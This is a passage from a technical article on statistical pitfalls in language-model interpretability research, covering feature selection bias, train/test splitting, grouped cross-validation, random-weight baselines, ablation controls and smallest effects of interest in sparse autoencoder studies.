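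If each template counts as one bet, rather than each prompt, an e-value of 297 requires at least nine templates, because an even-odds bet can at most double the money. That minimum assumes staking everything each time and winning every bet. Staking half the money each time raises the minimum to 15. Under Asiaee's betting rule for certifying a score of 0.90, the account grows by at most 5% per step, so certification takes at least 62 steps. The digit classifier needed 64 steps even with no units removed.

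Asiaee assumes independent inputs. If a program draws each prompt at random from a fixed set of templates, the certificate is valid for prompts from that program. The same rule would require at least 62 templates to claim that the circuit would recover 90% of the behaviour on new templates, however many prompts each template supplies.

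## Choosing features on some documents and measuring them on others

The corrections described so far limit how many false features reach a list of discoveries. But the measured effects of the listed features tend to be too large, because luck helped each feature get onto the list.

Suppose that none of the 24,576 features in the 500-document example is related to complaints, and that each score is a difference divided by its standard error. The scores then roughly follow a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares formulas for the average size of the largest of n such scores. One simple formula estimates this average as the value that a single score stays below with probability 0.5264^(1/n). It gives about 2.5 standard errors for 100 features, a little over 4 for 24,576, and about 5 for the 2.1 million features of the GPT-4o dictionary. These figures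 assume independent features, and near-copies would lower them somewhat.

If every feature had the comma feature's standard error of 0.16 percentage points, the feature with the largest difference would seem to fire on about 0.65 percentage points more of the tokens in complaints. Its expected difference in 500 new letters would be zero.

Selection also inflates estimates of real effects, especially weak ones. Suppose the researcher reports only features that score above the Bonferroni threshold of 4.75. A feature whose true difference is 3 standard errors passes in just 4% of samples, and its average score in those samples is 5.2, which is 72% too high. A feature whose true difference is 6 standard errors passes in 89% of samples, with an average score of 6.2. Raising the threshold would remove more false discoveries but further exaggerate the weak effects that still pass.

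### Splitting the letters

The usual remedy is to choose features on some documents and measure them on others:

1. Divide the letters at random into a selection half and a test half, each with 125 complaints and 125 other letters. Keep every token of a letter on the same side, along with any other letters from the same customer.
2. Use the selection half freely to rank features, read passages and try different layers.
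3. Write down a short list, say 20 features, and the test to use, before looking at the test half.
4. Test only those 20 features on the test half, with the letter as the unit.
5. Correct for 20 tests, and report the test-half estimates for all 20.

Testing only the 20 chosen features lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 4.75 standard errors to 3.02. The p-values are valid however the researcher chose the features, so there is no need to count the analyses abandoned during selection. But the test half can be used only once. If the researcher finds nothing and goes back for another 20 features, testing them on the same letters turns the test half into selection data. Reporting all 20 estimates also matters, because even among 20 null scores the largest averages 1.9 standard errors.

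Splitting the letters into a selection half and a test half reduces power. Suppose a feature's true difference is 5 standard errors in the full sample and few other features have real effects. A Bonferroni test on all 500 letters would detect it 60% of the time. In 250 letters the standard error is larger, so the same difference is only 3.5 standard errors. The feature ranks in the top 20 in the selection half 57% of the time and then passes the test 70% of the time, so it is detected 40% of the time overall. With a list of 200 features, it is more likely to be selected but less likely to pass the test, and the overall detection rate is 37%.

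If the researcher only wants to know which features differ, and has a valid p-value for each, it is therefore better to use all the letters and correct for multiple testing across the whole dictionary. Splitting is worth the lost power when the researcher wants to report effect sizes, or when the selection involved judgements that no correction can account for. It also suits ablation experiments, where ablating each of 24,576 features in turn may take too much compute.

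Guo and colleagues used held-out prompts to compare ways of choosing features. They ran their tests and picked candidate features on 7,063 prompts, and measured all gradients and ablation effects on 1,755 others. On the held-out prompts, features chosen by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the output had larger average ablation effects than those chosen by correlations, rank tests or probe coefficients. Holding out prompts matters because gradient estimates and ablation effects from the same prompts would share chance variation, giving the gradient method an unfair advantage.

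*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) holds out features as well as text. It trains a model on one set of features to predict which can be steered with few side effects, uses the model to rank a separate set, and steers the selected features on new passages. This tests whether the selection rule works for features that were not used to train the model.

### How HypotheSAEs tests its hypotheses

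In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for finding properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. They choose features on some texts and measure them on others. They train the sparse autoencoder on embeddings, each of which summarises a whole text as one list of numbers, so they don't need to pool tokens.

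Features are selected with a lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The penalty is adjusted until 20 features remain. GPT-4o then compares texts on which a feature fires strongly with texts on which it fires weakly, and proposes a description of the feature, such as "asks a question directly to the reader".

The test uses texts held out from all the earlier steps. GPT-4o-mini marks whether each description applies to each text, and a regression predicts the outcome from all 20 sets of marks together. A hypothesis counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Because the regression includes all 20, a hypothesis that only rewords another is unlikely to pass.

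Across headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches, 45 of the 60 hypotheses passed, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. Movva and colleagues held out 4,400 of about 14,200 headline pairs, a much larger share than in the other datasets, to increase statistical power.

The held-out test applies to the description, so a feature that predicts clicks can still fail if GPT-4o described it badly. Movva and colleagues prove that if the description and the feature agree with 90% precision and recall, the gap in outcome between texts with and without the described property differs from the feature's own gap by at most about 0.1. The significant gaps for headlines ranged from 0.09 to 0.26, so this bound alone would have given little assurance about the smaller ones, and the held-out test was necessary.

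A member of Congress has the same party label in every speech, and the 12,000 held-out speeches come from at most about 540 members. Some of the 15 significant hypotheses about party could therefore reflect the habits of a few members who speak often, unless both the split and the standard errors group speeches by speaker.

### When one split is too unstable

A different random division of the 500 letters would produce a different list and different p-values. *P-values for high-dimensional regression* (2008) calls this a "p-value lottery" and proposes repeating the split many times. A feature gets a p-value of 1 in any split where it is not on the list. Doubling the median of a feature's corrected p-values across the splits gives a valid combined p-value. Choosing whichever percentile gives the smallest p-value would be invalid without a further correction for the search, which the paper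 also provides.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting*, treat the two halves the same way. They estimate each feature's effect in both halves and combine the estimates into a score that is large and positive when both halves show a strong effect in the same direction. As with knockoffs, they use the number of very negative scores to estimate the number of false discoveries.

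Dai and colleagues then repeat the split and calculate an inclusion rate for each feature. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) describes this rate as the feature's average score across splits, where the score is 1/R if the feature is among the R features selected in that split and 0 if it isn't. Dai and colleagues report that repetition recovers the power lost to splitting, and that the share of false discoveries varied less than with the other methods they tried. Their proofs cover large samples and particular families of models. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) combines the splits differently, and its method did better in simulations where features were strongly correlated, as they are in most dictionaries.

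Repeated splits are worthwhile when the main result is the list of selected features and each repetition takes little compute. They don't provide unbiased effect sizes, because after many splits the researcher has used every letter to choose features. Estimating effect sizes still requires a set of letters that was never used for selection.

Selective inference corrects for selection without splitting the documents. It compares a feature's score only with scores that pass the same threshold. Of the null features that pass 4.75, 28% score at least 5.0, so a score of 5.0 has a p-value of 0.28 after allowing for selection. For a score of 6.0, the p-value is 0.001. The correction also shrinks the estimated effect. The true effect that best explains a score of 5.0 is only about 1.2 standard errors, while for 6.0 it is 5.7.

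This would be most attractive when there are too few documents to split, as with a dozen templates. But the calculation relies on the extreme tail of the normal distribution, which is least reliable in small samples. The researcher must also be able to write the selection rule as a formula, which rules out dropping features because their top passages looked uninteresting. For most interpretability work, one split with a large test set is simpler and safer.

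### Keeping groups whole when testing probes

Researchers usually test a probe by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. If they assign the tokens of the 500 letters to folds at random, almost every letter appears in all five, and about 96% of test tokens have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. The probe can then do well just by recognising each letter, a risk seen in the experiment with 50 responses. Grouped folds prevent this by keeping all of a letter's tokens in the same fold.

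In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) measured how splitting data by answer rather than by question affects detectors that use a model's activations to predict whether its answer is false. With ten answers per question and about a quarter of the data in the test set, splitting by answer puts a given question in both the training and test sets 94% of the time. Splitting by question prevents this overlap.

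The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both splits use the same answers, labels and training procedure. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random false answer above a random correct one, so guessing gives 50%. HARP is an existing detector, and LOTUS is the paper's own.

| Questions | Detector | Split by answer | Split by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | HARP | 81.0% | 67.7% |
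| NQ-Open | LOTUS | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| TyDiQA | HARP | 91.8% | 79.9% |
| TyDiQA | LOTUS | 94.7% | 87.9% |
| TriviaQA | HARP | 92.5% | 88.8% |
| TriviaQA | LOTUS | 94.1% | 91.7% |

The leak can also distort comparisons. On TyDiQA, LOTUS's lead is 3 points when the data are split by answer and 8 points when they are split by question. The two splits produce training and test sets of almost the same size, so a reader can't tell from the results which one the researcher used.

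Even with grouped folds, a detector could score well by identifying difficult questions without distinguishing true answers from false ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore also compare answers only with other answers to the same question. A detector that gives all ten answers to a question the same score gets 50% on this measure.

How much leakage changes a score depends on how well the group predicts the label. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests 1,138 financial questions about 278 documents, random folds inflated the AUROC by up to 0.03. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed scores by no more than 0.003 in five models. Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split divided a pair between the training and test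 sets, the probe tended to give the test example its partner's label. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, well below chance, compared with 56% when pairs stayed together.

Sometimes the data should be split by a unit other than the document. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes to sort vocabulary tokens into categories, and 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant in the training set that differed only in capitals or spaces. When variants were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy for one category stayed at exactly 50% throughout the model's training, so the success measured with the original split had come entirely from these near-copies. Accuracy for most of the 35 categories was still much better than chance.

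In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes scored close to 1.0 in a control experiment designed to contain no useful signal. Short or formulaic responses had produced identical or nearly identical average activations, and some of these duplicates appeared in both the training and test sets. A near-perfect score on a control is a good reason to check for duplicates, which is easy to do.

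Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates the reported accuracy, even with grouped folds. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests them all on the same 100 letters. If the layers' errors were independent, the best score would average about 58%. Real layers make overlapping errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but the researcher should still use grouped folds within the training data to choose the layer.

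### The token where a feature fires hardest

Holding out documents protects only against luck in the choice of documents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that selecting features with large ablation effects often picks features that depend on the dictionary's random seed, because these features mainly reconstruct a single dominant direction in the activations. Their effects might well repeat on new documents, but another training run might not produce the same features.

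In ablation studies, researchers often also choose the token at which to measure a feature's effect, though they seldom think of this as selection. A feature may fire on hundreds of tokens, and researchers who measure its effect at only one conventionally use the token where it fires most strongly. That token depends on the dictionary, as Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*. A researcher who compares two dictionaries this way will often measure the same feature at different places in the text.

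To see how much this matters, Noël trained six dictionaries for each of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. The six started from the same weights and trained on the same 12 million tokens, but each had a different setting, such as a lower learning rate, fewer features active at once or a different order of training text. Because they shared starting weights, a feature with a given number stood for roughly the same thing in all six. Noël then measured how much ablating a feature changed the model's next-token predictions.

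On 384 passages of 512 tokens each, a feature had the same top token in two dictionaries only 13.9% of the time for Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% for Gemma-3-1B. Picking at random among the tokens where the feature fired would have given 3.5% for Gemma-2-2B. Agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 passages to 10.0% with 1,536, because more text added more candidates for the top token. Top tokens also differed between Google's released dictionaries. Even when features in two of these dictionaries had almost identical directions, their top tokens matched at most about 60% of the time.

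Noël then divided the variance of the measured effects into components. The interaction component measures how much a feature's effect varies between dictionaries, after accounting for the average effect of each feature and each dictionary. A large interaction would suggest that which features matter depends on the dictionary.

| Model | Interaction at each dictionary's own top tokens | Interaction at shared tokens |
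|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Both columns cover the same features, 93 for the first model and 53 for the second, measured at six tokens each. The shared tokens are ones where the feature fires in all six dictionaries. Noël sets negative estimates to zero, so 0.0% means he detected no interaction, though a small one may exist. A second rule for choosing shared tokens gave 0.0% and 6.3%, so part of the drop for Gemma-3-1B came from the first rule.

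Some of the fall may also come from how Noël calculates the interaction. His formula has no separate term for the token. It treats a feature's six tokens as independent repetitions within each dictionary, and subtracts a sixth of the variance between them to correct for the noise left in their average. When all six dictionaries use the same tokens, differences between tokens affect every dictionary alike and add little to the interaction, so the subtraction makes the interaction look too small. His published coefficients imply that the subtraction is about 8% of the variance for Gemma-2-2B and 10% for Gemma-3-1B, which is close to the whole fall in both cases. If he applied the formula unchanged to the shared tokens, the true interaction there could be well above zero. An analysis with a term for tokens would settle this.

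The disagreement about top tokens doesn't depend on that formula, and there is good evidence that the choice of token matters. In an earlier run with 200 features, 67.4% of the variance was between tokens for the same feature in the same dictionary. By that run's figures, when a study measures each feature at one token, only about 17% of the variation in its results reflects stable differences between features. Averaging over six tokens raises this to 42%.

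Noël had concluded from that earlier run that causal importance is not a property of the feature. He withdrew the conclusion because he had measured each dictionary at its own top tokens, so he couldn't tell disagreement between dictionaries from differences between tokens. He was right to withdraw it even if the interaction turns out to be larger than his new estimate. He also reports that several explanations looked significant on 96 passages but failed on 384, and that he withdrew five claims during the project.

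A researcher studying one dictionary can avoid the convention by randomly sampling a few of the tokens where the feature fires in each held-out document, then averaging the effects by document. This estimates the effect of ablation where the feature typically fires, instead of at its most extreme token. A comparison of dictionaries should use the same tokens for all of them.

Experiments also need to report the size of the intervention, because removing a feature where it fires most strongly changes the activation most. Noël compared a trained dictionary's rarest features with similar features from an untrained one. The trained features had 0.68 times the raw effect of the untrained ones, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of change to the activation. Both differences were statistically significant, so the choice of scale reversed the conclusion.

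Noël also audited five papers from 2023 to 2026 that ablate single features and report the size of the effect. In the sections he reviewed, four didn't state which token they used. The fifth, Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, used one hand-picked token in its case studies. The audit covers only what the papers report, and Noël expects some of the researchers applied controls without describing them. In his own earlier draft, he used the top token without mentioning it because he hadn't seen it as a choice.

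## What the null hypothesis should be, and what rejecting it shows

A p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis that was tested. For most of the tests described so far, that null hypothesis is that a feature's firing is not associated with a label. Interpretability papers often claim more, for example that the model learned the feature or that it uses the feature to produce its output. Each of these claims requires its own null hypothesis and a different comparison.

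| Null hypothesis | Comparison | What rejecting it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No association | Documents with and without the label | The feature's firing predicts the label in this population |
| No more association than an untrained network or a random feature would show | The trained model and copies with random weights, or learned features and random ones | Training contributed to the association |
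| No effect | The model's output with and without the feature | The output depends on the feature |

### An exclamation-mark feature

Suppose the highest-scoring feature in the 500-document example fires on exclamation marks. It fires on 1.2% of the tokens in complaints and 0.6% of those in the other letters, and the difference has a clustered standard error of 0.1 percentage points. The difference is therefore 6 standard errors, which exceeds the Bonferroni threshold of 4.75, so the researcher rejects the null hypothesis of no association. The rejection is correct because people who complain do use more exclamation marks.

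The researcher then makes 20 copies of the model with random weights, trains a dictionary on each and repeats the analysis. Feature numbers don't correspond between dictionaries, so a fair test compares the highest score in each. The highest score is at least 6 in 11 of the 20 copies, and the permutation-test formula gives a p-value of (11 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.57. Random copies can score this high because an exclamation mark is a single token, and even a random network gives it a distinctive activation.

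Finally, the researcher asks the model whether each letter is a complaint, once with the feature intact and once with it ablated. Ablation lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.01 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.02. Perhaps the model relies on words such as "refund" instead. The test of association was valid, but there is still no evidence that training produced the association or that the model uses the feature.

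### BERT with random weights

The November 2026 version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the untrained-network comparison to BERT, an older language model from Google. It trains one probe on each layer of BERT, then does the same on 100 copies with random weights.

The first task was to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies at the 5% level. At each layer, at least five of the 100 copies did as well as BERT.

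BERT's training may still have added information about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers and, with 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of, say, 70% has a margin of error of about 3 points. The number of copies also limits the test, as the number of shuffles limits a permutation test. With only 100 copies, no single layer could pass a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers.

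The second task was to predict each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. A word's identity often determines whether it is a noun or a verb, and random layers preserve that identity. The comparison measures what BERT adds to the information in a word's identity.

For the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160M. The copies kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer), and only the later weights were random. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network.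 A researcher who compared the last layer only with random guessing would credit the layers with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

### Interpretability scores for random transformers

Researchers often judge a dictionary by an automated interpretability score. A language model describes a feature based on passages where the feature fires. The same model or another one then uses the description to predict where the feature fires in other passages. If the predictions are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

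For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored 100 features from each dictionary. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer they tested. The scores differed more in the smallest models, so the title slightly overstates the results.

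They also tried giving every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, so that "cat" had a different vector each time it appeared. The scores were close to chance, even though all the other weights were trained. So the scoring method does fail when there is nothing consistent to describe, but a consistent vector for each token seems to be enough for a high score.

The features themselves did differ between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A description such as "fires on the word 'cat'" is easy to write and check, so a dictionary of such features scores well.

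Another approach keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly with Gemma-2-2B. Their partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Accuracy at predicting a concept from the single best feature was 0.69 for the partly random dictionaries and 0.72 for the fully trained ones. On a test of whether editing features changes one fact about a city without changing others, they scored 0.73 and 0.72 respectively.

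The close match in editing comes from the most lenient baseline, which let each feature's direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. This constraint allows a direction to reach a similarity of about 0.6 to some meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and in one comparison the share of variance that the dictionary reconstructed fell from 85% to 58%.

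The prediction result is harder to dismiss. At one setting, fixed random directions and learned ones gave the same accuracy, 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, since some of its 73,728 features will line up with almost any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment on sparse autoencoders.

Some measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the individual dimensions of three models for 175 targets each. In copies with random weights, two of the models had no targets that reached the paper's threshold, and the third had 11. The paper used only one random copy per model, so we can't tell how much these counts vary between copies, but zero out of 175 is very different from the overlap that Heap and colleagues found.

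### What a random network still computes

A random network has learned nothing, but it does process its input. Heap and colleagues give a simple model of why a sparse autoencoder can find features in the result. Suppose each token's vector x is a combination of a few active properties:

x = Dz + noise

Here z is a long list of properties, nearly all of them zero for any one token, and each column of D is the direction for one property. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

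Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Multiplying x by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse list z the same. A sparse autoencoder that could recover z from x may therefore be able to recover it from Wx. In experiments with small random networks that also had a non-linear step, the outputs looked at least as sparse as the inputs, so random layers may even make recovery easier.

This explanation fits language because most words and topics are rare, so the input is sparse before any network processes it. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess games that used dictionaries and found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork needn't be sparse in the list of moves, so a random network has less sparsity to pass on.

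If a network with random weights gets the same score as a trained one, a high score is not evidence of learned computation. This result can also discredit the claim that training created a particular association, but it can't show that the information is absent or useless. For example, a monitor that detects complaints by their exclamation marks works equally well whether or not training contributed to that ability.

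*PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) shows how the comparison can mislead. Patil and colleagues searched small networks trained to solve physics equations for features that followed 25 physical quantities, such as the steepness of a shock wave. Every quantity passed a permutation test by more than five standard deviations. But the test shuffled values between neighbouring points in space and time, which is the same mistake as shuffling tokens within a document, so they set the test aside.

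One study compared each network with 20 others, 5 of them untrained and 15 trained on different equations. Only 13 of the 25 quantities exceeded the 95th percentile of these null networks, but one or two would do so by chance, so this is good evidence that training produced some of the features.

The network for the heat equation solved its equation with an error of only 0.1%, but it did not beat the null networks on any of its three quantities. The solution is so smooth that almost any network contains something resembling it. The network for a fast-moving wave failed to solve its equation, with an error of 98%, but its features beat the null networks on all four quantities. A network that has learned its task can therefore fail this comparison, and passing it shows only that training changed something relevant to the measure, not that the network learned its task.

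The choice of null network also determines what the experiment tests. Randomising every weight tests what training adds beyond the architecture and tokenisation. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the other weights tests what the later layers add. Testing whether the content of the training data matters requires a second network trained on different data. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, uses random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Its main comparison is between a model trained on children's stories and one trained on code, because both went through the same training procedure.

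### Removing features and measuring the damage

Removing any active feature changes the activation, which nearly always changes the output slightly. The null hypothesis of exactly zero effect is therefore false for almost every active feature. A useful ablation experiment tests whether the damage is specific to the concept and larger than the damage from removing a similar feature.

Wu (2026), in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this with four dictionaries from two Pythia models. For each feature, he found the token that was most over-represented immediately after the feature fired and called it the feature's concept. He defined enrichment as how many times more common the concept token was in that position than in the text overall. On different articles, he then ablated the 150 most enriched features in each dictionary, all with enrichment above 4. An ablation supported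 the feature if it hurt predictions of the concept token significantly more than predictions of other tokens.

Each feature had three controls from the same layer, which fired about as often and as strongly but had different concepts. Excluding features that couldn't be tested left 405. Ablation supported 45% of these features and 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% interval for the difference, which accounts for several features sharing a concept, was 29 to 58 percentage points.

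The 0.5% slightly exaggerates the contrast, because he applied a majority rule to the three controls, which makes a chance success very unlikely. With only one control per feature, 2% passed, close to the 2.5% expected by chance. The difference was then 43 points, so the conclusion barely changes.

The 45% is less certain. Wu excluded 191 features because their concepts were too rare in the articles reserved for ablation, and 118 of those had the same concept, the "send" in "Townsend". All 140 occurrences of that token in the articles used to select features were in a single article. Counting the excluded features as unsupported would reduce the 45% to 31%. Wu also revised the analysis after seeing the results of a first run, which had followed a plan fixed in advance. That run gave 46% for selected features and 7% for controls, so the gap doesn't depend on the revisions.

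A feature can fail an ablation test because the test is insensitive. Wu checked for this by using the model's gradients to calculate directions that should affect the concept token, then ablating them. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, and it supported 40% of the enriched features and none of the controls. In one layer of the larger model, it detected only 7%, and removing the direction usually had the opposite of the intended effect, so failing the test in that layer can't count against a feature.

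Ablation can also miss features that have a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two components both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Removing one component changes nothing because the other still copies the input, but switching one on when the input is 0 changes the output. Wu similarly activated features where they were normally inactive. This test supported 65% of the 405 features, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. He ran no matched controls for activation, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the 45%.

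The layer at which the researcher intervenes also matters. In the physics networks, the output is a weighted sum of the last layer's units, so removing a feature there changes the output exactly where the feature was active, and the experiment only repeats the association. Patil and colleagues therefore also intervened one and two layers earlier, where the change is processed further before it reaches the output. On average, 48% to 49% of the change fell in the fifth of the domain where the concept was strongest, compared with 21% to 26% for control features that changed the output by the same total amount.

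### Why a probe can't predict an ablation

If two features are exact copies and the later layers read only the second, a probe on the first will predict the output perfectly, but changing the first won't affect the output. Guo and colleagues use this example to explain why no amount of observational data can determine what an intervention would do. The data contain no case in which one copy changes and the other doesn't.

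A gradient can distinguish the copies because it measures how much the output would change if one activation changed slightly and everything else stayed the same. Multiplying the gradient by the change ablation makes to the activation gives a prediction of ablation's effect on the output for each prompt. Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with real ablations in four models, counting only ablations that had some effect. The gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

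Random guessing would give 50%, so the probe's result needs explaining. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe read only the last token of the prompt. In three of the four models, the gradient predicted a measurable effect for about a third of the selected features, while the probe predicted no effect, or almost none, for those same features. Almost none of these features fired on the last token, so the low figures are partly due to reading only that token. But probes that averaged over all positions still overstated the effects overall, so reading more tokens does not solve the problem.

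Gradients are also limited because they describe small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered a feature by up to its highest observed activation, the gradient almost always predicted the direction of the effect correctly. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half its size for most features. Claims about large interventions therefore still require real ablations, though gradients can help choose which ones to run.

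### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

Researchers can also intervene on the text, which tests what makes a feature fire rather than what the feature does. The study of reasoning features described earlier selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. The differences were medium to large by the usual standards, averaging 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations depending on the model, layer and dataset.

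The researchers then inserted a few of each feature's most strongly activating tokens into ordinary web text. This significantly increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the configuration. The text still contained no reasoning, so these features respond at least partly to vocabulary, though they could also respond to something about the reasoning itself.

For 248 features that the inserted tokens didn't trigger, a language model guessed what pattern each one detected and wrote counterexamples. Some were passages without reasoning that contained the pattern, and others were paraphrases of real reasoning that avoided it. All 248 features failed this test, typically because they responded to phrases such as "Let's break down". But the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and it might have found them even for a feature that usually tracked reasoning.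 The result is therefore strong evidence against calling any of these features a pure reasoning detector, but only weak evidence that the model being studied lacks features that help it reason.

The features did fire more on reasoning texts, and a larger sample would have confirmed that the original differences were not due to chance.

### Why large samples make trivial effects significant

Complaints differ from other letters in so many ways that almost no feature fires at exactly the same rate in both. The null hypothesis of no difference is therefore false for nearly every feature in the dictionary, and whether a feature's difference is statistically significant depends mostly on how many letters the researcher has.

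Suppose the comma feature fires on 5.1% of tokens in complaints and 5.0% in other letters. With 500 letters, the clustered standard error is 0.16 percentage points, so the difference is only 0.6 standard errors. With 50,000 letters, the standard error falls to 0.016 points and the same difference is 6 standard errors, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for all 24,576 features. Clustering and multiple-testing corrections can't prevent this rejection, because the difference is real, though too small to matter.

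The place-name experiment can mislead in a similar way. The embeddings beat random guessing by about 100 standard deviations, and the last layers beat random layers by about 25. These numbers are large because the baselines hardly varied. For the embeddings, an R² of 0.45 at 100 standard deviations implies a baseline standard deviation of only about 0.0045. An advantage of only 0.02 would still have been more than four standard deviations.

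Testing only whether an effect exists can also miss a large difference in its size. *The Standardization Trap* (2026) studies models that make predictions from tables of data, and measures a kind of curvature in how they respond to labels. The curvature was above zero in both trained and random networks, so testing whether it existed couldn't distinguish them. A different measure, of the size of the part of the curvature that mattered, was at least 29.5% for every query to a trained model and at most 3.4% for every query to a random copy.

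### Setting a smallest effect of interest

It is better to decide in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, and to test against that value instead of zero. The threshold can come from the intended use of the result. For example, if the researcher wants to know whether the model would classify letters differently without a feature, the threshold could be a change of answer on 1% of letters. It can also come from negative controls, such as random features or untrained networks, because an effect no larger than theirs is hard to interpret, however precisely the researcher measures it.

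Patil and colleagues combined a control with a fixed margin. Before training networks on three new equations, they predicted that probes would recover each term of the equation with an R² at least 0.05 above the 95th percentile of the null networks. All six terms passed, and the smallest gap was about 0.18, so any margin up to that size would have given the same result. They also predicted that R² for one easy quantity, the overall size of the solution, would not exceed the null networks' result by the margin. It didn't, which was a useful check that the margin wasn't too easy to pass.

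After fixing the threshold, the researcher compares it with the whole confidence interval. Suppose there are 5,000 letters and the smallest difference of interest is 1 percentage point. The intervals below extend 4.75 standard errors on either side of the estimate, to correct for testing every feature in the dictionary.

| Feature | Estimated difference | Interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
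| Similar to the comma feature | 0.4 points | 0.15 to 0.65 | Real but too small to matter |
| Similar to the comma feature | 2.0 points | 1.75 to 2.25 | Large enough to matter |
| Similar to the French feature | 2.0 points | −0.4 to 4.4 | Undecided |

For features similar to the comma feature, a test against zero would count both the 0.4-point and the 2.0-point differences as discoveries, although only the larger one matters. The undecided feature needs more letters, and it would be wrong to report it as having no effect.

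One threshold in percentage points won't suit every feature. The cat feature fires on only 0.2% of tokens overall, so a difference of 1 point would be five times its overall rate. A ratio of firing rates would suit rare features better, but it is unstable for features that fire in only a few letters.

Many papers divide the difference by the standard deviation instead, but the result depends on the unit of analysis. A 0.4-point difference in the comma feature is 0.22 standard deviations when the unit is a letter and about 0.02 when it is a token. With letters as the unit, the figure would rise to 0.36 if the letters were 2,000 tokens long instead of 200, because chance variation averages out in longer texts. A conventional label such as "medium effect" means little unless readers know the unit and the length of the texts. For ablations, the change in the model's answers is usually easier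 to interpret than any standardised figure.

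## How many published claims would survive

No study appears to have recomputed a sample of published interpretability results with document-level standard errors and a correction for the number of features, so the share that would remain significant is unknown. In *Mechanist* (2026), AI systems reproduced 16 recent interpretability papers, but the study graded how the systems handled data, experiments and analysis, not the papers' findings.

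Readers can still judge some papers for themselves, because a reported score often implies how much clustering the result could withstand.

### How much clustering a result can withstand

Suppose a paper reports a feature whose token-level score is z standard errors from zero. Dividing z by the square root of the design effect gives the document-level score, which has to exceed c, the critical value after correcting for multiple tests. The result therefore survives if

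design effect < (z/c)²

With a Bonferroni correction over 24,576 features, the critical value c is 4.75. A z-score of 10 computed as if tokens were independent stays above c only if correlation between tokens inflates the variance by a factor of less than about 4.4. If each document has 200 tokens, the feature's within-document correlation ρ has to be below about 0.017.

| Token-level score | Largest design effect | Largest ρ, 200 tokens per document | Largest ρ, 2,000 tokens per document |
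|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.017 | 0.0017 |
| 20 | 17.7 | 0.084 | 0.0084 |
| 50 | 111 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
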